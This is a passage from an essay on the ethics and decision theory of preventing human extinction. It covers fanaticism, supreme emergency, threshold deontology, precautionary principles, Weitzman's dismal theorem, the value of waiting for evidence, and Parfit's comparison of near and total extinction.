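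His example is a choice between donating $2,000 to one of two charities. The first would certainly use it to save a person from dying of malaria. The second studies computing with positronium, an exotic form of matter that may be common in the far future, in the hope of letting happy minds exist forever. Even if the donation had only a 1 in 10^100 chance of making this work, giving to the research would have the higher expected value, because so many lives would be at stake.

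Estimates of extinction risk can have the same structure. Bostrom estimated that a future civilisation could support the equivalent of at least 10^52 human lives, and in 2013 he gave this figure a 1 percent chance of being right. He concluded that reducing existential risk by a billionth of a billionth of a percentage point would still be worth a hundred billion times as much as a billion lives. His figures give 10^30 lives, ten billion times more than he stated. Tarsney (2023), in *Against Anti-Fanaticism*, expects many people to find this reasoning fanatical. It implies that a government could sacrifice a billion people for a measure that would almost certainly achieve nothing.

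Rejecting fanaticism is harder than it looks. In *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values*, Beckstead and Thomas (2023) imagine a dying person with a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil offers to exchange it for a ticket for ten years that works with probability 0.999, then for one that gives a hundred years with probability 0.999², and so on. Each trade multiplies the prize by ten and lowers the chance by only 0.1 percent, so each seems worth making. After 50,000 trades, the person has a ticket for 10^50,000 years with less than one chance in 10^21 of working, and dies that night.

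Beckstead and Thomas show that every theory of such choices has at least one of three unattractive features. On a "reckless" theory, every trade in the series is worth making, so it is worth giving up any certain good for a tiny chance of a vast one. On a "timid" theory, some trade in a series like this is not worth making, however much larger the prize becomes and however slightly its probability falls. Any theory that is neither reckless nor timid implies that A can be better than B, and B better than C, without A being better than C.

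### What bounded value costs

The most natural way to avoid recklessness is to put a ceiling on value. If no outcome can be more than, say, a thousand times as good as a long and happy life, then a small enough chance of even the best outcome is worth less than that life. The devil's later offers then stop being improvements, because the prize is already close to the ceiling.

But a ceiling has strange consequences. Beckstead and Thomas describe a raffle with a 10 percent chance of saving 1,000 people. On a timid theory, this might be no worse than a 9.9 percent chance of saving any number of people. The raffle would clearly be better if 99 out of every 100 wins saved 10,000 people and the other saved 999. We can repeat this change, each time multiplying the larger number by ten and subtracting one from the smaller. After a thousand changes, the raffle has a 9.9 percent chance of saving 10^1,003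 people and otherwise saves nobody. If every change is an improvement, this final raffle must be better than the original, which contradicts the timid theory.

A ceiling on value also makes the value of an action depend on events it cannot affect. If enough good things had happened in distant galaxies long ago, the universe's value would already be close to the maximum, and rescuing hundreds of millions of people from extreme poverty would add almost nothing. A floor on how bad things can get seems even less plausible, since Beckstead and Thomas see no reason why each additional year of suffering should matter less than the last.

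Ignoring all probabilities below some threshold isn't a simple solution either. An even chance of ten more years of happy life is obviously worth having. But those years could go in countless slightly different ways, each with a tiny probability, so someone who applied the threshold to each possibility separately would ignore them all.

Tarsney argues that a ceiling may not prevent the behaviour that people find fanatical. Humanity usually has a substantial chance of surviving anyway, and efforts to reduce extinction risk raise that chance very slightly. They rarely offer a tiny chance of survival to a doomed world. Suppose that extinction is worth 0, the ceiling is 1 and a good future is worth 0.9. Suppose also that giving money to poor people would certainly add a trillionth, while spending it on safety would raise humanity's chance of survival by two trillionths. The safety spending is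 better because it adds 1.8 trillionths in expectation. The ceiling does limit how much people should sacrifice, however, since raising the chance of survival by two trillionths could never justify a sacrifice of 0.1.

Wilkinson concludes that fanaticism is more plausible than the alternatives. He points out that intuitions about small probabilities are unreliable. In one study, jurors were as likely to convict on fingerprint evidence when the chance of a false match was 1 in 100 as when it was 1 in 1 million. He also argues that people who reject fanaticism must let their decisions depend on what happened in ancient Egypt, for much the same reason that distant galaxies matter under a ceiling. His later paper, *Egyptology and Fanaticism* (2023), defends this argument against recent objections.

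Tarsney prefers a middle position, in which rationality requires neither fanaticism nor anti-fanaticism. *Formal Decision Theory Is an Optional Tool* (2024) goes further and treats decision theory as a tool that fails when values are huge, and that people can sometimes set aside without being irrational.

The dispute over fanaticism matters less when a response has a good chance of working. If extinction is certain and a programme has a 60 percent chance of preventing it, we can conclude that the programme may be worth a great deal without relying on fanaticism. But if certain extinction licenses *any* response, it also licenses measures with almost no chance of success. When people have something to lose, the case for such a measure may depend entirely on whether fanaticism is correct.

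### A rationale for almost anything

A measure may be wrong even if it has a good chance of success. In *The Hinge of History*, Singer (2021) warns about the focus on extinction and gives historical examples. Lenin and Stalin used Marx's vision of communism as the goal of history to justify their crimes, and the Nazis thought that a "Thousand-Year Reich" was reason enough to exterminate or enslave people. Singer does not suggest that anyone now working on extinction risk would accept atrocities, but he adds that Marx never imagined a regime ruling by terror in his name. Singer recommends reducing the risk in ways that also help people alive now and in the near future, such as relieving poverty and providing education.

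Several readers objected when the column appeared on the Effective Altruism Forum. One argued that almost any moral view that ranks some problems above others could be used to justify atrocities, including Singer's own concern for the billions of animals on farms. Another pointed out that a view can be dangerous to publicise and still be true. Readers also doubted that relieving poverty would reduce extinction risk as much as work aimed directly at that risk.

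Singer's examples are better evidence about how people judge such matters than evidence against caring about the future. Stalin's terror imposed enormous and certain harm for the sake of a utopia that never came. A consequentialist, who judges acts by their results, can condemn it for that reason alone. Repression can also be disastrous for the future, since a permanent totalitarian regime would be an existential catastrophe by Bostrom's definition.

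In *Democratising Risk*, Cremer and Kemp (2024) use "response risk" to mean the possibility that measures against catastrophe will do more harm than good. One of their examples is Bostrom's argument that preventing some catastrophes might require extremely intrusive surveillance and policing, which an authoritarian state could exploit. They note that some people may like this solution while others find it appalling, which is one reason they want a wider public to help decide.

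Many consequentialists think that people often get better results by following firm rules than by calculating the consequences of each act. Rendall uses this idea to defend the philosopher Hans Jonas's principle that predictions of doom should carry more weight than predictions of bliss. For a small number of apocalyptic dangers, Rendall would rule out gambling with humanity's future rather than calculate the expected value each time.

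The same reasoning supports a firm rule against atrocities, because leaders are likely to exaggerate dangers when it suits them. But the two rules conflict if an atrocity seems to be the only way to prevent extinction. A consequentialist must then decide which rule has better results overall, and if the stakes are vast enough, even a small chance that the leaders are right may outweigh a long record of false alarms. Appealing to rules therefore offers less protection against extreme measures when the supposed danger is greatest.

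### Supreme emergency

People who believe in rights that do not depend on results limit emergency measures differently. In *Just and Unjust Wars* (1977), the political theorist Michael Walzer holds that deliberately killing civilians is wrong even when it would help win a just war, but he makes an exception for a "supreme emergency", a phrase he takes from Winston Churchill.

Walzer requires a danger to be both imminent and of an exceptionally terrible kind. Imminence roughly corresponds to the certainty of an absolute outcome, and the gravity of the danger to the outcome's totality.

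The match is not exact. A catastrophe might be certain but a century away, which would leave time to look for a response that violates nobody's rights. A threat can also be grave enough without ending humanity. Walzer's main example is the threat of a Nazi victory in Europe, and he is hesitantly inclined to allow the exception when a single political community faces destruction.

He thinks that Britain may have met both tests when it was fighting Germany alone and bombers were its only effective means of attack. Bombing German cities, and so deliberately killing civilians, might then have been defensible, but it was not defensible once the Soviet Union and the United States had joined the war and the danger of defeat had receded. The bombing continued, and most of its victims died after the emergency had passed. The example shows how easily a measure can outlast the danger that was supposed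 to justify it.

Walzer does not think that the victims lose their rights, even in a real emergency. In his view, leaders who override those rights may be doing what they must, but they are still guilty of a wrong. He also thinks nuclear weapons have made supreme emergency a permanent condition, and he accepts deterrence, with its threat to kill millions of civilians, as a bad way of coping with it. An exception meant to last a few months can therefore become a standing policy.

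### Where rights give way

Threshold deontology turns this kind of exception into a general theory. Deontologists hold that some acts are wrong even when they would have the best results. Threshold deontologists add that people may violate a right when respecting it would cause a great enough harm. On this view, torturing an innocent person to save two others would be wrong, but doing so to save a million might not be. In *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), the philosopher Robert Nozick left open whether people may violate rights to avoid "catastrophic moral horror".

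The legal philosopher Larry Alexander objected in *Deontology at the Threshold* (2000) that any choice of threshold seems arbitrary. If the threshold is a million deaths, an innocent person's right outweighs 999,999 lives but not a million. A consequentialist avoids this jump by weighing every death from the start. Defenders of thresholds can reply that many boundaries are vague. Nobody can say how many grains make a heap, but heaps exist. Human extinction would be above any plausible threshold, even if its exact location is unclear. Defenders can also set higher thresholds for worse violations, so that preventing a given harm might justify seizing property but not torture.

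Probability makes the threshold harder to place. Suppose the threshold is a million *expected* deaths. Since about 8 billion people are alive, an act that reduced the chance of extinction by 1 in 8,000 would meet it. If future generations also count, and the Earth could support 10^16 more lives, a reduction of 1 in 10 billion would be enough. The threshold would then do almost nothing to restrain anyone with a slightly credible story about extinction.

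The alternative is to require that the harm be likely as well as great, as Walzer does with imminence. That adds another threshold, which is just as hard to place. Rights could also then block a response to a 1 percent chance of extinction, even if there were no other way to reduce it. A consequentialist will object that 80 million expected deaths are too many to accept for the sake of a rule. One reader who replied to Singer argues that failing to act can be atrocious too, as when rich countries did not intervene in the Rwandan genocide. Another reader answers that people can have a duty to prevent atrocities and a stronger duty not to commit them.

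### From any response to the best available one

These moral views nearly agree in the most extreme case. If everyone will certainly die soon unless someone commits a terrible act, a consequentialist and a threshold deontologist can both permit the act, and Walzer can permit it while still calling it a wrong. Only someone who believes that certain rights hold whatever the consequences would refuse to permit it.

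But the permission holds only if the act is necessary. The harsh programme in the table above is no more likely to work than the modest one, so even a person who valued survival above all else would have no reason to choose it. If it violated rights that the modest one did not, Walzer and the threshold deontologist would forbid it. The permission also does not cover a measure that is more likely to cause extinction than to prevent it.

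The extreme programme is the hard case because it adds one more percentage point to the chance of survival, so anyone who gives survival absolute priority must choose it. But on the finite model it is much worse than the modest programme, and a threshold deontologist would ask whether one percentage point justifies what the programme does to people. Certain extinction therefore gives people a very strong reason to find the response most likely to succeed, but they still need to compare it with the next best.

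## What changes when the catastrophe is uncertain?

If extinction is only probable, part of the cost of preventing it falls on worlds that would have survived anyway.

If 100 worlds each face a 90 percent chance of extinction, ten survive on average. A response that halves the danger raises that number to 55, but every surviving world loses some of its value because of the response. Doing nothing would leave ten worlds at full value, so the response breaks even if each of the 55 loses 45/55 of its value, or about 82 percent. When the catastrophe would destroy all value, the largest acceptable loss equals the share of surviving worlds that would have perished without the response.

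### When people know the odds

The same calculation works for any probability. In each row of this table, the response halves the chance of extinction.

| Chance of extinction without the response | Worlds in 100 that survive anyway | Worlds the response saves | Acceptable sacrifice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0 | 50 | 100% |
| 99% | 1 | 49.5 | 98% |
| 90% | 10 | 45 | 82% |
| 50% | 50 | 25 | 33% |
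| 10% | 90 | 5 | 5.3% |
| 1% | 99 | 0.5 | 0.5% |

The acceptable sacrifice falls fastest when the probability of extinction drops just below certainty. It falls from 100 percent to 82 percent as the probability goes from 100 to 90 percent, but by only 5.3 points as the probability goes from 10 percent to zero. The drop near certainty is even steeper for the weak responses considered earlier, so two people who both think extinction very likely can disagree widely about how much to sacrifice for a weak response if only one of them thinks extinction is certain.

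A high risk does not justify a large sacrifice if the response barely reduces it. Cutting the chance of extinction from 90 percent to 89.1 percent justifies giving up about 8 percent of value. Cutting it from 10 percent to 1 percent justifies slightly more, about 9 percent, even though the initial risk is much lower.

The initial risk still matters when the cost is a share of whatever survives. Cutting the risk by five percentage points justifies a sacrifice of up to 5.3 percent if the risk was 10 percent, but up to 33 percent if it was 90 percent, because the world is then less likely to survive to bear the cost. If people instead pay a fixed amount in advance, the limit is 5 percent in both cases, so only the reduction in risk matters.

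### Weak and strong precaution

These calculations need a probability, and nobody can find the probability of human extinction by counting past cases. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Precautionary Principles* distinguishes three situations. Under "risk", people know the possible outcomes and can assign probabilities. Under "uncertainty", they know the outcomes but have no precise probabilities, and under "ignorance", they do not know all the outcomes. Anyone willing to make a best guess at p can still use the table, but precautionary principles appeal mainly to people who distrust such guesses.

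They also grew out of past mistakes. Regulators often ignored possible harms, such as lung disease from asbestos, because scientists had not yet proved the causal link. By the time scientists had proof, it was often too late to prevent severe damage.

The 1992 Rio Declaration, which governments adopted at a United Nations conference, contains a weak version of the precautionary principle. It rules out using a lack of full scientific certainty as a reason to postpone "cost-effective measures" against threats of serious or irreversible damage. The Wingspread statement, which came out of a 1998 conference of scientists, lawyers, policymakers and environmentalists, contains a stronger version. It calls for precautions whenever an activity threatens health or the environment, even if the causal links are not fully established, and it puts the burden of proof on whoever proposes the activity.

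The weak version is compatible with everything in the table. A 10 percent chance of extinction is a good reason to act, and the words "cost-effective" allow a limit on the cost. But the weak version does not help anyone find that limit. The strong version states no limit, although the Wingspread statement requires people to examine all the alternatives, including taking no action.

Sunstein (2005), in *Cost-Benefit Analysis and the Environment*, objects that the precautionary principle "approaches incoherence". Most decisions carry risks on all sides, and regulation creates risks of its own, so the principle forbids the measures it seems to require. Manson's similar objection to the catastrophe principle relied on far-fetched possibilities, such as emissions cuts leading to nuclear war, but Sunstein's does not. For example, a country that gives up nuclear power to avoid accidents may burn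 more coal, and coal smoke certainly kills people, so a strong precautionary principle would rule out both nuclear power and coal.

Sunstein prefers cost-benefit analysis, but he accepts maximin as a possible fallback for regulators who have no probabilities.

In *Irreversible and Catastrophic* (2006), Sunstein replaced the general precautionary principle with two narrower ones. Under his Irreversible Harm Precautionary Principle, regulators who lack information should pay to keep the option of preventing the harm later. Under his Catastrophic Harm Precautionary Principle, they should take special care over worst-case scenarios, because people sometimes fail to appreciate the expected value of very large losses, politicians put off measures whose costs come now and whose benefits come much later, and some probabilities are unknown. Correcting for the first two problems would only bring policy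 closer to what expected value already recommends, so only unknown probabilities could justify going further.

### When guarding against the worst case is reasonable

In 2006, Stephen Gardiner tried to identify the cases where maximin makes sense, using conditions he adapted from Rawls. As the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists them, people must have no reliable knowledge of the probabilities and must care relatively little about gains above the minimum that maximin guarantees. The options they reject must have unacceptable outcomes, and the threats must be realistic. Gardiner's everyday example is buying insurance.

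Sunstein replied that the condition that people care little for potential gains limits the principle to trivial cases, since people hardly need a principle to give up what they do not care about. He also thought the condition ruled out action on climate change, because such action is very expensive. Gardiner (2010), in *Ethics and climate change*, answers that a large sum of money may still be a small loss. Suppose people could rule out catastrophic climate change and guarantee everyone a decent life by accumulating luxury goods two years more slowly. The luxuries they gave up might be worth a great deal of money, but losing them would matter little compared with what people had secured.

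His example depends on the guarantee. Without one, maximin can favour doing nothing, as it did for the safety programme that left some risk of extinction. The philosopher Sven Ove Hansson's example of a dying lake, described in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, is similar, but it also shows that another cautious rule can lead to a different choice from maximin. Adding iron acetate might save the lake, but it would harm the land animals that drink from it. Scientists hold three opinions about what would happen, and nobody knows which is right. The death of the lake is valued at −12 and the harm to the animals at −5.

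| | Only treatment saves the lake | The lake recovers anyway | The lake dies anyway |
|---|---|---|---|
| Add iron acetate | −5 | −5 | −17 |
| Do nothing | −12 | 0 | −12 |

Maximin favours doing nothing, because the worst result of treatment is −17 and the worst result of doing nothing is −12. Hansson accepts this as the cautious choice. Another rule, minimax regret, compares each result with the best one possible in the same circumstances. It favours treatment, because treatment is at most 5 worse than doing nothing, whereas doing nothing is 7 worse than treatment if the lake would have survived only with treatment.

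Neither rule uses probabilities, and they give opposite advice. A probability settles the matter. Treatment always has a downside of 5 and has a benefit of 12 only if it saves the patient's life, so it is worthwhile if the chance of that is above 5/12, or about 42 percent. People can decide without a precise estimate if they can judge whether the chance is above or below 42 percent.

Another criticism of Gardiner is that precaution is not a single rule. *There is no core to precaution* argues that a few practices from navigation match people's intuitions about precaution better than his principle does, and that nobody can rank these practices from weak to strong.

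### Is precaution consistent with rational choice?

Martin Peterson's second result from 2006, discussed earlier with lexical priority, is that precaution conflicts with letting people accept a higher chance of catastrophe in exchange for better prospects if catastrophe is avoided. The conflict arises even for a modest principle that forbids an act only when it is significantly more likely than the alternative to end in catastrophe, the possible catastrophes are equally bad, and neither is negligibly unlikely.

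Thomas Boyer-Kassem replied that Peterson's assumptions exclude the cases for which people want the principle. Peterson's proof requires that people can compare the value of any two options. In many real decisions, people cannot make those comparisons and may not be able to say which outcomes are more likely.

Stewart proves that the conflict remains without these assumptions. It arises if, in even one pair of options, a person may permissibly choose the act that is significantly more likely to end in catastrophe. That act need not be better than the other, and the two may be impossible to compare. The proof also answers the philosopher Daniel Steel, who objected that nobody could say exactly how much extra prosperity would offset a given increase in risk, because it does not need an exact figure.

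Few people could uphold the principle by refusing every such trade, since even driving to a friend's house for dinner raises the risk of death. A defender could call that extra risk negligible, but would then have to say how large a risk must be to count.

Stewart suggests a compromise that considers trade-offs first and precaution second. Suppose credible estimates of the risk of extinction range from 1 to 20 percent, and nobody can narrow them down. A response would remove the risk but sacrifice 5 percent of value, so it is worth 0.95 on every estimate, while doing nothing is worth between 0.80 and 0.99. The first step is to discard any option that is not best on at least one estimate. Both options remain, because doing nothing is best if the risk is 1 percent and responding is best if it is 20 percent. The second, precautionary step is to choose the option with the higher minimum value.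 The response has a minimum of 0.95, against 0.80 for doing nothing, so on this rule people should respond.

A response that sacrificed 25 percent of value would be worth 0.75. It would not be the best option on any of the estimates, so the rule would discard it at the start. In this example, the acceptable sacrifice is 20 percent, the highest credible estimate of the risk. If people could not rule out any probability of extinction, even certainty, the rule would permit any sacrifice for a response that was sure to work. The dispute over precaution is then about which estimates are credible.

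### Giving more weight to bad outcomes

A person can also be cautious when the probabilities are known. In *Weighing the Risks of Climate Change*, Buchak (2019) argues that people may reasonably give bad outcomes more weight than their probability alone justifies. In her example, an "industrious" policy places no limit on carbon emissions. It has a 5 percent chance of a climate disaster worth −10,000 to future people, and otherwise gives them 500. A "precautionary" policy cuts the chance of the same disaster to 1 percent but otherwise gives them 0.

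The expected values are −25 for the industrious policy and −100 for the precautionary one, so someone who maximises expected value would not cut emissions. Buchak replaces the probability of avoiding disaster with a smaller weight. In one example, she raises it to the power of 2.5, which reduces 0.95 to about 0.88 and 0.99 to about 0.975. The industrious policy is then worth about −764 and the precautionary policy about −248. Even a power of 1.2 reverses the ranking.

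Buchak thinks that many attitudes to risk are reasonable, so her case for the precautionary policy depends on who bears the risk. We do not know what risks future people would accept. She argues that when we choose for people whose attitudes to risk we do not know, we should assume they are as cautious as a reasonable person could be. For example, a carpool driver should ask the passengers before driving with broken seat belts, but does not need to ask before making them late by repairing the belts.

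Her rule still limits the acceptable cost. Applying it to the table above with the same power of 2.5 raises the acceptable sacrifice for halving a 10 percent risk of extinction from 5.3 percent to about 12.6 percent. She rejects maximin as unreasonable because it gives good outcomes no weight. She also says her rule satisfies the conditions that Peterson found incompatible with the precautionary principle.

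Her later paper, *Philosophical foundations for worst-case arguments*, distinguishes this kind of caution from aversion to ambiguity, which means deciding as if unknown probabilities were unfavourable. Once scientists have a better estimate of the probability, someone who dislikes ambiguity no longer has that reason for caution, but someone who cares more about bad outcomes still has a reason to be cautious.

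### Acting on a theory one doubts

Some models of global systems predict catastrophe if certain human activities continue, but the models are far from certain. In *A Prudential Argument for Precaution under Uncertainty and High Risk*, Haller argues that self-interest is reason enough for precaution, even for people who are not convinced by the models. Arguments for precaution often appeal to duties to other people or future generations, but Haller addresses readers who are unmoved by such duties.

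He draws on Pascal and on the philosopher William James, who argued that people may sometimes commit themselves before the evidence is in, if the choice is important and unavoidable. Decisions about catastrophe often meet both conditions. Someone who waits for proof before cutting emissions is in effect choosing to keep emitting in the meantime.

Rendall gives a medical example of why the most likely theory may be the wrong one to act on. A doctor can treat a patient's moderate acne with either of two drugs. One will relieve the acne but not cure it. The other has a 90 percent chance of curing it and a 10 percent chance of killing the patient. The second drug would probably give the better result, but the doctor should obviously prescribe the first.

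This kind of argument does not require anyone to exaggerate the danger. In the doctor's case, a 10 percent chance that the second drug will kill the patient is enough. Some versions of the precautionary principle do require exaggeration, because they give evidence of harm more weight than evidence of safety. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports the objection that this would distort people's beliefs and hold back science, and so might do more harm than good in the long run.

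A prudential argument is also weaker for people who have less at stake. A catastrophe in 200 years would not directly harm people now alive, so they have little self-interested reason to prevent it unless they care about their descendants or what they leave behind.

### The dismal theorem

In *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change* (2009), Martin Weitzman went further and tried to show that uncertainty could make willingness to pay unlimited. His result, which he called the "dismal theorem", combines a common assumption about the value of consumption with a claim about how little people know.

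The assumption is that extra consumption is worth more to people the poorer they are. Economists often suppose that the value of one more unit is proportional to 1/C^η, where C is consumption and η measures how quickly that value rises as consumption falls. If η is 2, a unit is worth four times as much to someone whose consumption has halved, and 100 times as much to someone whose consumption has fallen by 90%. As consumption approaches zero, the value of another unit rises without limit.

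The claim about knowledge is about the tails of a probability distribution, which contain its most extreme outcomes. A bell curve has thin tails, so the probability of an outcome quickly falls to almost zero as the outcome gets more extreme. But scientists have no experience of a planet with ten or twenty degrees of warming, and they have to estimate how widely outcomes could vary as well as the average. If they are unsure which of many wide and narrow bell curves is right, the combined distribution has fat tails, meaning that extreme outcomes are still unlikely but their probability falls much more slowly.

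As a simplified example, suppose that η is 2 and that each further tenfold fall in future consumption is ten times less likely than the one before. Each outcome's contribution to the expected value of an extra unit is the outcome's probability multiplied by the unit's value in that outcome.

| Consumption falls to | Probability | Value of one more unit, compared with today | Contribution to expected value |
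|---|---|---|---|
| 1/10 of today's level | 1 in 100 | 100 | 1 |
| 1/100 | 1 in 1,000 | 10,000 | 10 |
| 1/1,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 1 million | 100 |
| 1/10,000 | 1 in 100,000 | 100 million | 1,000 |

The contributions grow as the outcomes become less likely. If the series never ends, their sum is infinite, so no finite amount of consumption today would be too much to give up for one more unit guaranteed in every future outcome. With a thinner tail, the contributions shrink. If each fall were a thousand times less likely than the one before, they would be 1, 0.1, 0.01 and so on, and their sum would never exceed about 1.11.

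This result does not straightforwardly support a policy that offers less than a guarantee. Halving every probability in the table would still leave an infinite sum. Once people are guaranteed even a small amount of consumption in every outcome, a further unit has only finite value, because nobody can fall below that amount.

### Nordhaus's reply and the effect of a cap

William Nordhaus, another leading climate economist, was the theorem's best-known critic. In *An Analysis of the Dismal Theorem*, Nordhaus (2009) grants that Weitzman makes an important point about the choice of probability distributions, but concludes that the theorem holds only under limited conditions, which many uncertain situations do not meet. Where those conditions do hold, according to Nordhaus (2010), society's expected loss is indefinitely large and economists cannot use standard tools such as cost-benefit analysis.

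In Rendall's summary, Nordhaus argued that a catastrophe would require the climate to be improbably sensitive to greenhouse gases, warming to be improbably damaging, and governments and scientists to remain improbably complacent as the danger signs appeared. He also objected to the reasoning itself, warning that if existential risks had infinite disvalue, it could be rational to fight preventive wars over barely visible shifts of power in the far future.

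The result is no longer infinite if there is any limit to how far consumption can fall. In the table, if consumption could not fall below a hundredth of today's level, the catastrophic outcomes would add about 11 to the value of a guaranteed unit. If the limit were a thousandth, they would add about 111, and if it were a ten-thousandth, about 1,111. Each tenfold change in the limit therefore changes the added value about tenfold. Nobody has good evidence about what an extra unit would be worth to people living on a thousandth of what we have now, so the calculation depends mostly on a number that is close to a guess.

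Weitzman knew this. His theorem is about what happens as such a limit is relaxed. He connected the limit to the value of a statistical life, which is the money value that agencies put on preventing one expected death. He later wrote that he was far more committed to the simple ideas behind his approach than to its technical details (Weitzman 2011).

Robert Pindyck showed in *Fat Tails, Thin Tails, and Climate Change Policy* (2011) that capping the value of an extra unit of consumption can also make the shape of the tail less important. With a cap, a thin-tailed distribution can justify paying more than a fat-tailed one, depending on how much damage it implies in less extreme cases.

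The model in the first section already caps the loss from extinction, because a catastrophe cannot destroy more than all the value there is. A fat tail therefore matters only for how much probability it gives to extinction and other large losses. If that probability is 3 percent, removing the whole danger is worth at most 3 percent of all value. An outcome worse than extinction could raise this figure, but it would still be finite if there were a limit to how bad that outcome could be.

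A more modest version of Weitzman's argument uses only the averaging from the fire insurance example, with no infinities. If two equally credible experts put the probability of extinction at 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 1 million, the average is about 1 in 2,000, so including the optimist's estimate only halves the expected loss.

### When to wait for evidence

So far the choice has been between responding now and doing nothing. But people can often wait, learn more and respond only if they need to.

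Suppose there is a 10 percent chance that a danger is real. If it is real, it will end everything unless people respond, and the response would remove it completely but permanently sacrifice 8 percent of value. Responding now is worth 0.92 and never responding is worth 0.90. If a study could reveal the truth in time, waiting for it would be worth

0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 0.92 = 0.992

Waiting is better than responding now by 0.072, the 8 percent sacrifice multiplied by the 90 percent chance that it would have been unnecessary. So a response that passes the test in the table may still be a mistake today, because the table only compares it with never responding.

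The case for waiting weakens if the danger may not wait too. Let q be the chance that a real danger strikes, or becomes impossible to stop, before the results arrive. With p as the probability that the danger is real and d as the sacrifice, waiting is better than responding now if

(1 − p)d > pq(1 − d)

The left side is the sacrifice that people expect to avoid by waiting, because the alarm may be false. The right side is the value they expect to lose by waiting, because the danger may be real and the response may come too late. In the example, waiting is better if q is below about 78 percent. If the response sacrificed only 1 percent of value, waiting would be better only if q were below about 9 percent. The limit would also be about 9 percent for the original response if the danger had a 50 percent chance of being real.

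An unreliable study has a similar effect. If it would report a real danger as harmless one time in five, people who trusted it would be as badly off as if q were 20 percent. Waiting is also pointless if the study could not change anyone's decision.

The value of q differs greatly between catastrophes. Nordhaus's point about complacency is partly that climate change would give warning, so governments could still change course. An engineered pandemic might spread around the world within weeks. No one would survive human extinction to learn from it, so the evidence has to come from theory, smaller accidents or near misses.

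Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher studied the effect of irreversibility in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (1974). Nobody can restore a wilderness once developers destroy it, but people who preserve it can still develop it later. If they expect to learn more, this flexibility has a value of its own, which can justify preserving the wilderness for now even if the expected benefits of development are slightly higher.

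Sunstein's principle for irreversible harm applies the same idea to regulation. If q is 5 percent in the earlier example, waiting without protection is worth about 0.987. A temporary measure that controlled the danger until the study was finished would raise this to 0.992, before subtracting any value the measure itself sacrificed. The measure would be worthwhile if it sacrificed less than about 0.46 percent of value. That limit is far below what the permanent response would sacrifice, but it may be enough to allow monitoring, a vaccine stockpile or a short delay.

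Precautions can also be irreversible. In *Irreversibilities and the Timing of Environmental Policy* (2000), Pindyck points out that greenhouse gases stay in the atmosphere for a long time, which favours acting early, but that money spent on cutting emissions is also hard to recover, which favours waiting. The balance depends on which mistake would be harder to undo. If the danger turns out to be imaginary, a government can lift a temporary ban but cannot undo a preventive war. Even with a temporary ban, people may have lost years of life and health to the delay.

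## What changes when the catastrophe is large but not total?

Many catastrophes would leave survivors, and how much that matters depends on how much worse extinction would be. The best-known answer comes from the philosopher Derek Parfit (1984), who compares peace, a nuclear war that kills 99 percent of the world's population and one that kills everyone at the end of *Reasons and Persons*. He expected most people to think the difference between peace and the first war is greater than the difference between the two wars, but he believed the second difference is "very much greater".

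Parfit's reason is how long the future could be. The Earth will remain habitable for at least another billion years, and civilisation began only a few thousand years ago. If civilisation's whole possible history lasted a day, everything so far would fit into a fraction of a second. Parfit thought two different groups would agree with him. Classical utilitarians would regret the loss of future happiness. Other people care little about total happiness but a great deal about science, art and progress towards a just world, and they would expect the highest achievements to come in future centuries.

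Killing 99 percent of 8 billion people means 7.92 billion deaths, and killing the last 1 percent adds 80 million. If only those deaths count, the first 99 percent are 99 times as great a loss as the last 1 percent. But if the survivors would have rebuilt, and Bostrom's 10^16 future lives count too, killing the last 1 percent is more than a million times worse than killing the first 99 percent. Rendall quotes a similar estimate, that a war with no survivors would be "something like a million times worse".

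### How people judge the comparison

In *The Psychology of Existential Risk*, Schubert, Caviola and Faber (2019) tested Parfit's guess about what most people think. They reduced the share of people killed from 99 percent to 80 percent, to make recovery more plausible, and replaced nuclear war with an unspecified catastrophe. Participants ranked no catastrophe, a catastrophe that kills 80 percent of people, and extinction from best to worst. Those who ranked them in that order then said whether the difference was greater between the first two or the last two.

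Some participants saw an altered version, in which the victims were zebras or the catastrophe made people sterile instead of killing them. Others read a reminder that humanity could have a long future if anyone survived. In the most optimistic version, survivors would recover and the future would be "better than today in every conceivable way". The table gives the share who thought that losing the last 20 percent would be worse than losing the first 80 percent.

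| Version | 1,251 British adults | 855 American adults | 196 Oxford students | 71 people who put existential risk first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 23% | 19% | 37% | 86% |
| Zebras | 44% | 35% | – | – |
| Sterility | 47% | 29% | – | – |
| Reminder of the long term | 50% | 39% | – | – |
| Wonderful future | 77% | 67% | 77% | 95% |

Parfit was right about most people. Schubert and colleagues conclude that people focus on the immediate deaths and overlook the long-term consequences unless someone mentions them. The sterility result is weaker evidence for this than the other results, because the difference from the original version was not statistically significant among Americans.

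They also conclude that the quality of the future matters to people, since the wonderful future persuaded many more participants than the reminder did. However, the survivors' recovery was only a possibility in the reminder but was guaranteed in the wonderful future, so some participants may have changed their answer because recovery was certain.

Even people who think extinction would be terrible would not sacrifice everything to prevent it. *Lay beliefs about the badness, likelihood, and importance of human extinction* (Coleman, Caviola and colleagues, 2026) found that the median American put the chance of extinction within a century at 5 percent. The same people thought the chance would have to reach about 30 percent before preventing extinction should be society's highest priority. In China, the medians were 15 and 40 percent. When another group of Americans ranked eight issues, preventing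 extinction came sixth on average, behind healthcare, poverty, education, homelessness, and law and order.

Ten to fifteen minutes of training in expected value did not change these priorities. Coleman and colleagues suggest that people's priorities may be fairly fixed, or that they already reason roughly in terms of expected value. The researchers did not measure how much participants cared about people now alive compared with future generations, and this relative concern could explain much of the result.

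### What decides the size of the difference

Let r be the chance that survivors eventually recover, and k the value of the future they would then have, as a fraction of the future without the war. If the present generation is a negligible part of all value, the war with survivors destroys

f = 1 − rk

Extinction destroys all expected value, so killing the last 1 percent of people destroys the share rk that would remain if they survived. Parfit's ranking is therefore correct if rk is more than one half. If survivors have a 90 percent chance of a full recovery, a war that kills 99 percent of people destroys 10 percent of expected value, and killing the last 1 percent destroys the other 90 percent.

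Nine is much less than a million because the estimate of a million treats recovery as certain, so the only loss from the war with survivors is the lives of people now alive. If there is even a small chance that civilisation never recovers, that war also puts the same vast future at risk, and the size of that future does not produce such a ratio. Someone who accepts Parfit's reasons should therefore also be very worried about catastrophes with survivors.

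The ranking also depends on how much future people count. On a person-affecting view, the future lives that extinction prevents do not count as a loss, so the first 99 percent of deaths matter far more than the last 1 percent. If the surviving 1 percent would certainly recover fully, Parfit's ranking holds as long as people now alive account for less than about half of all value.

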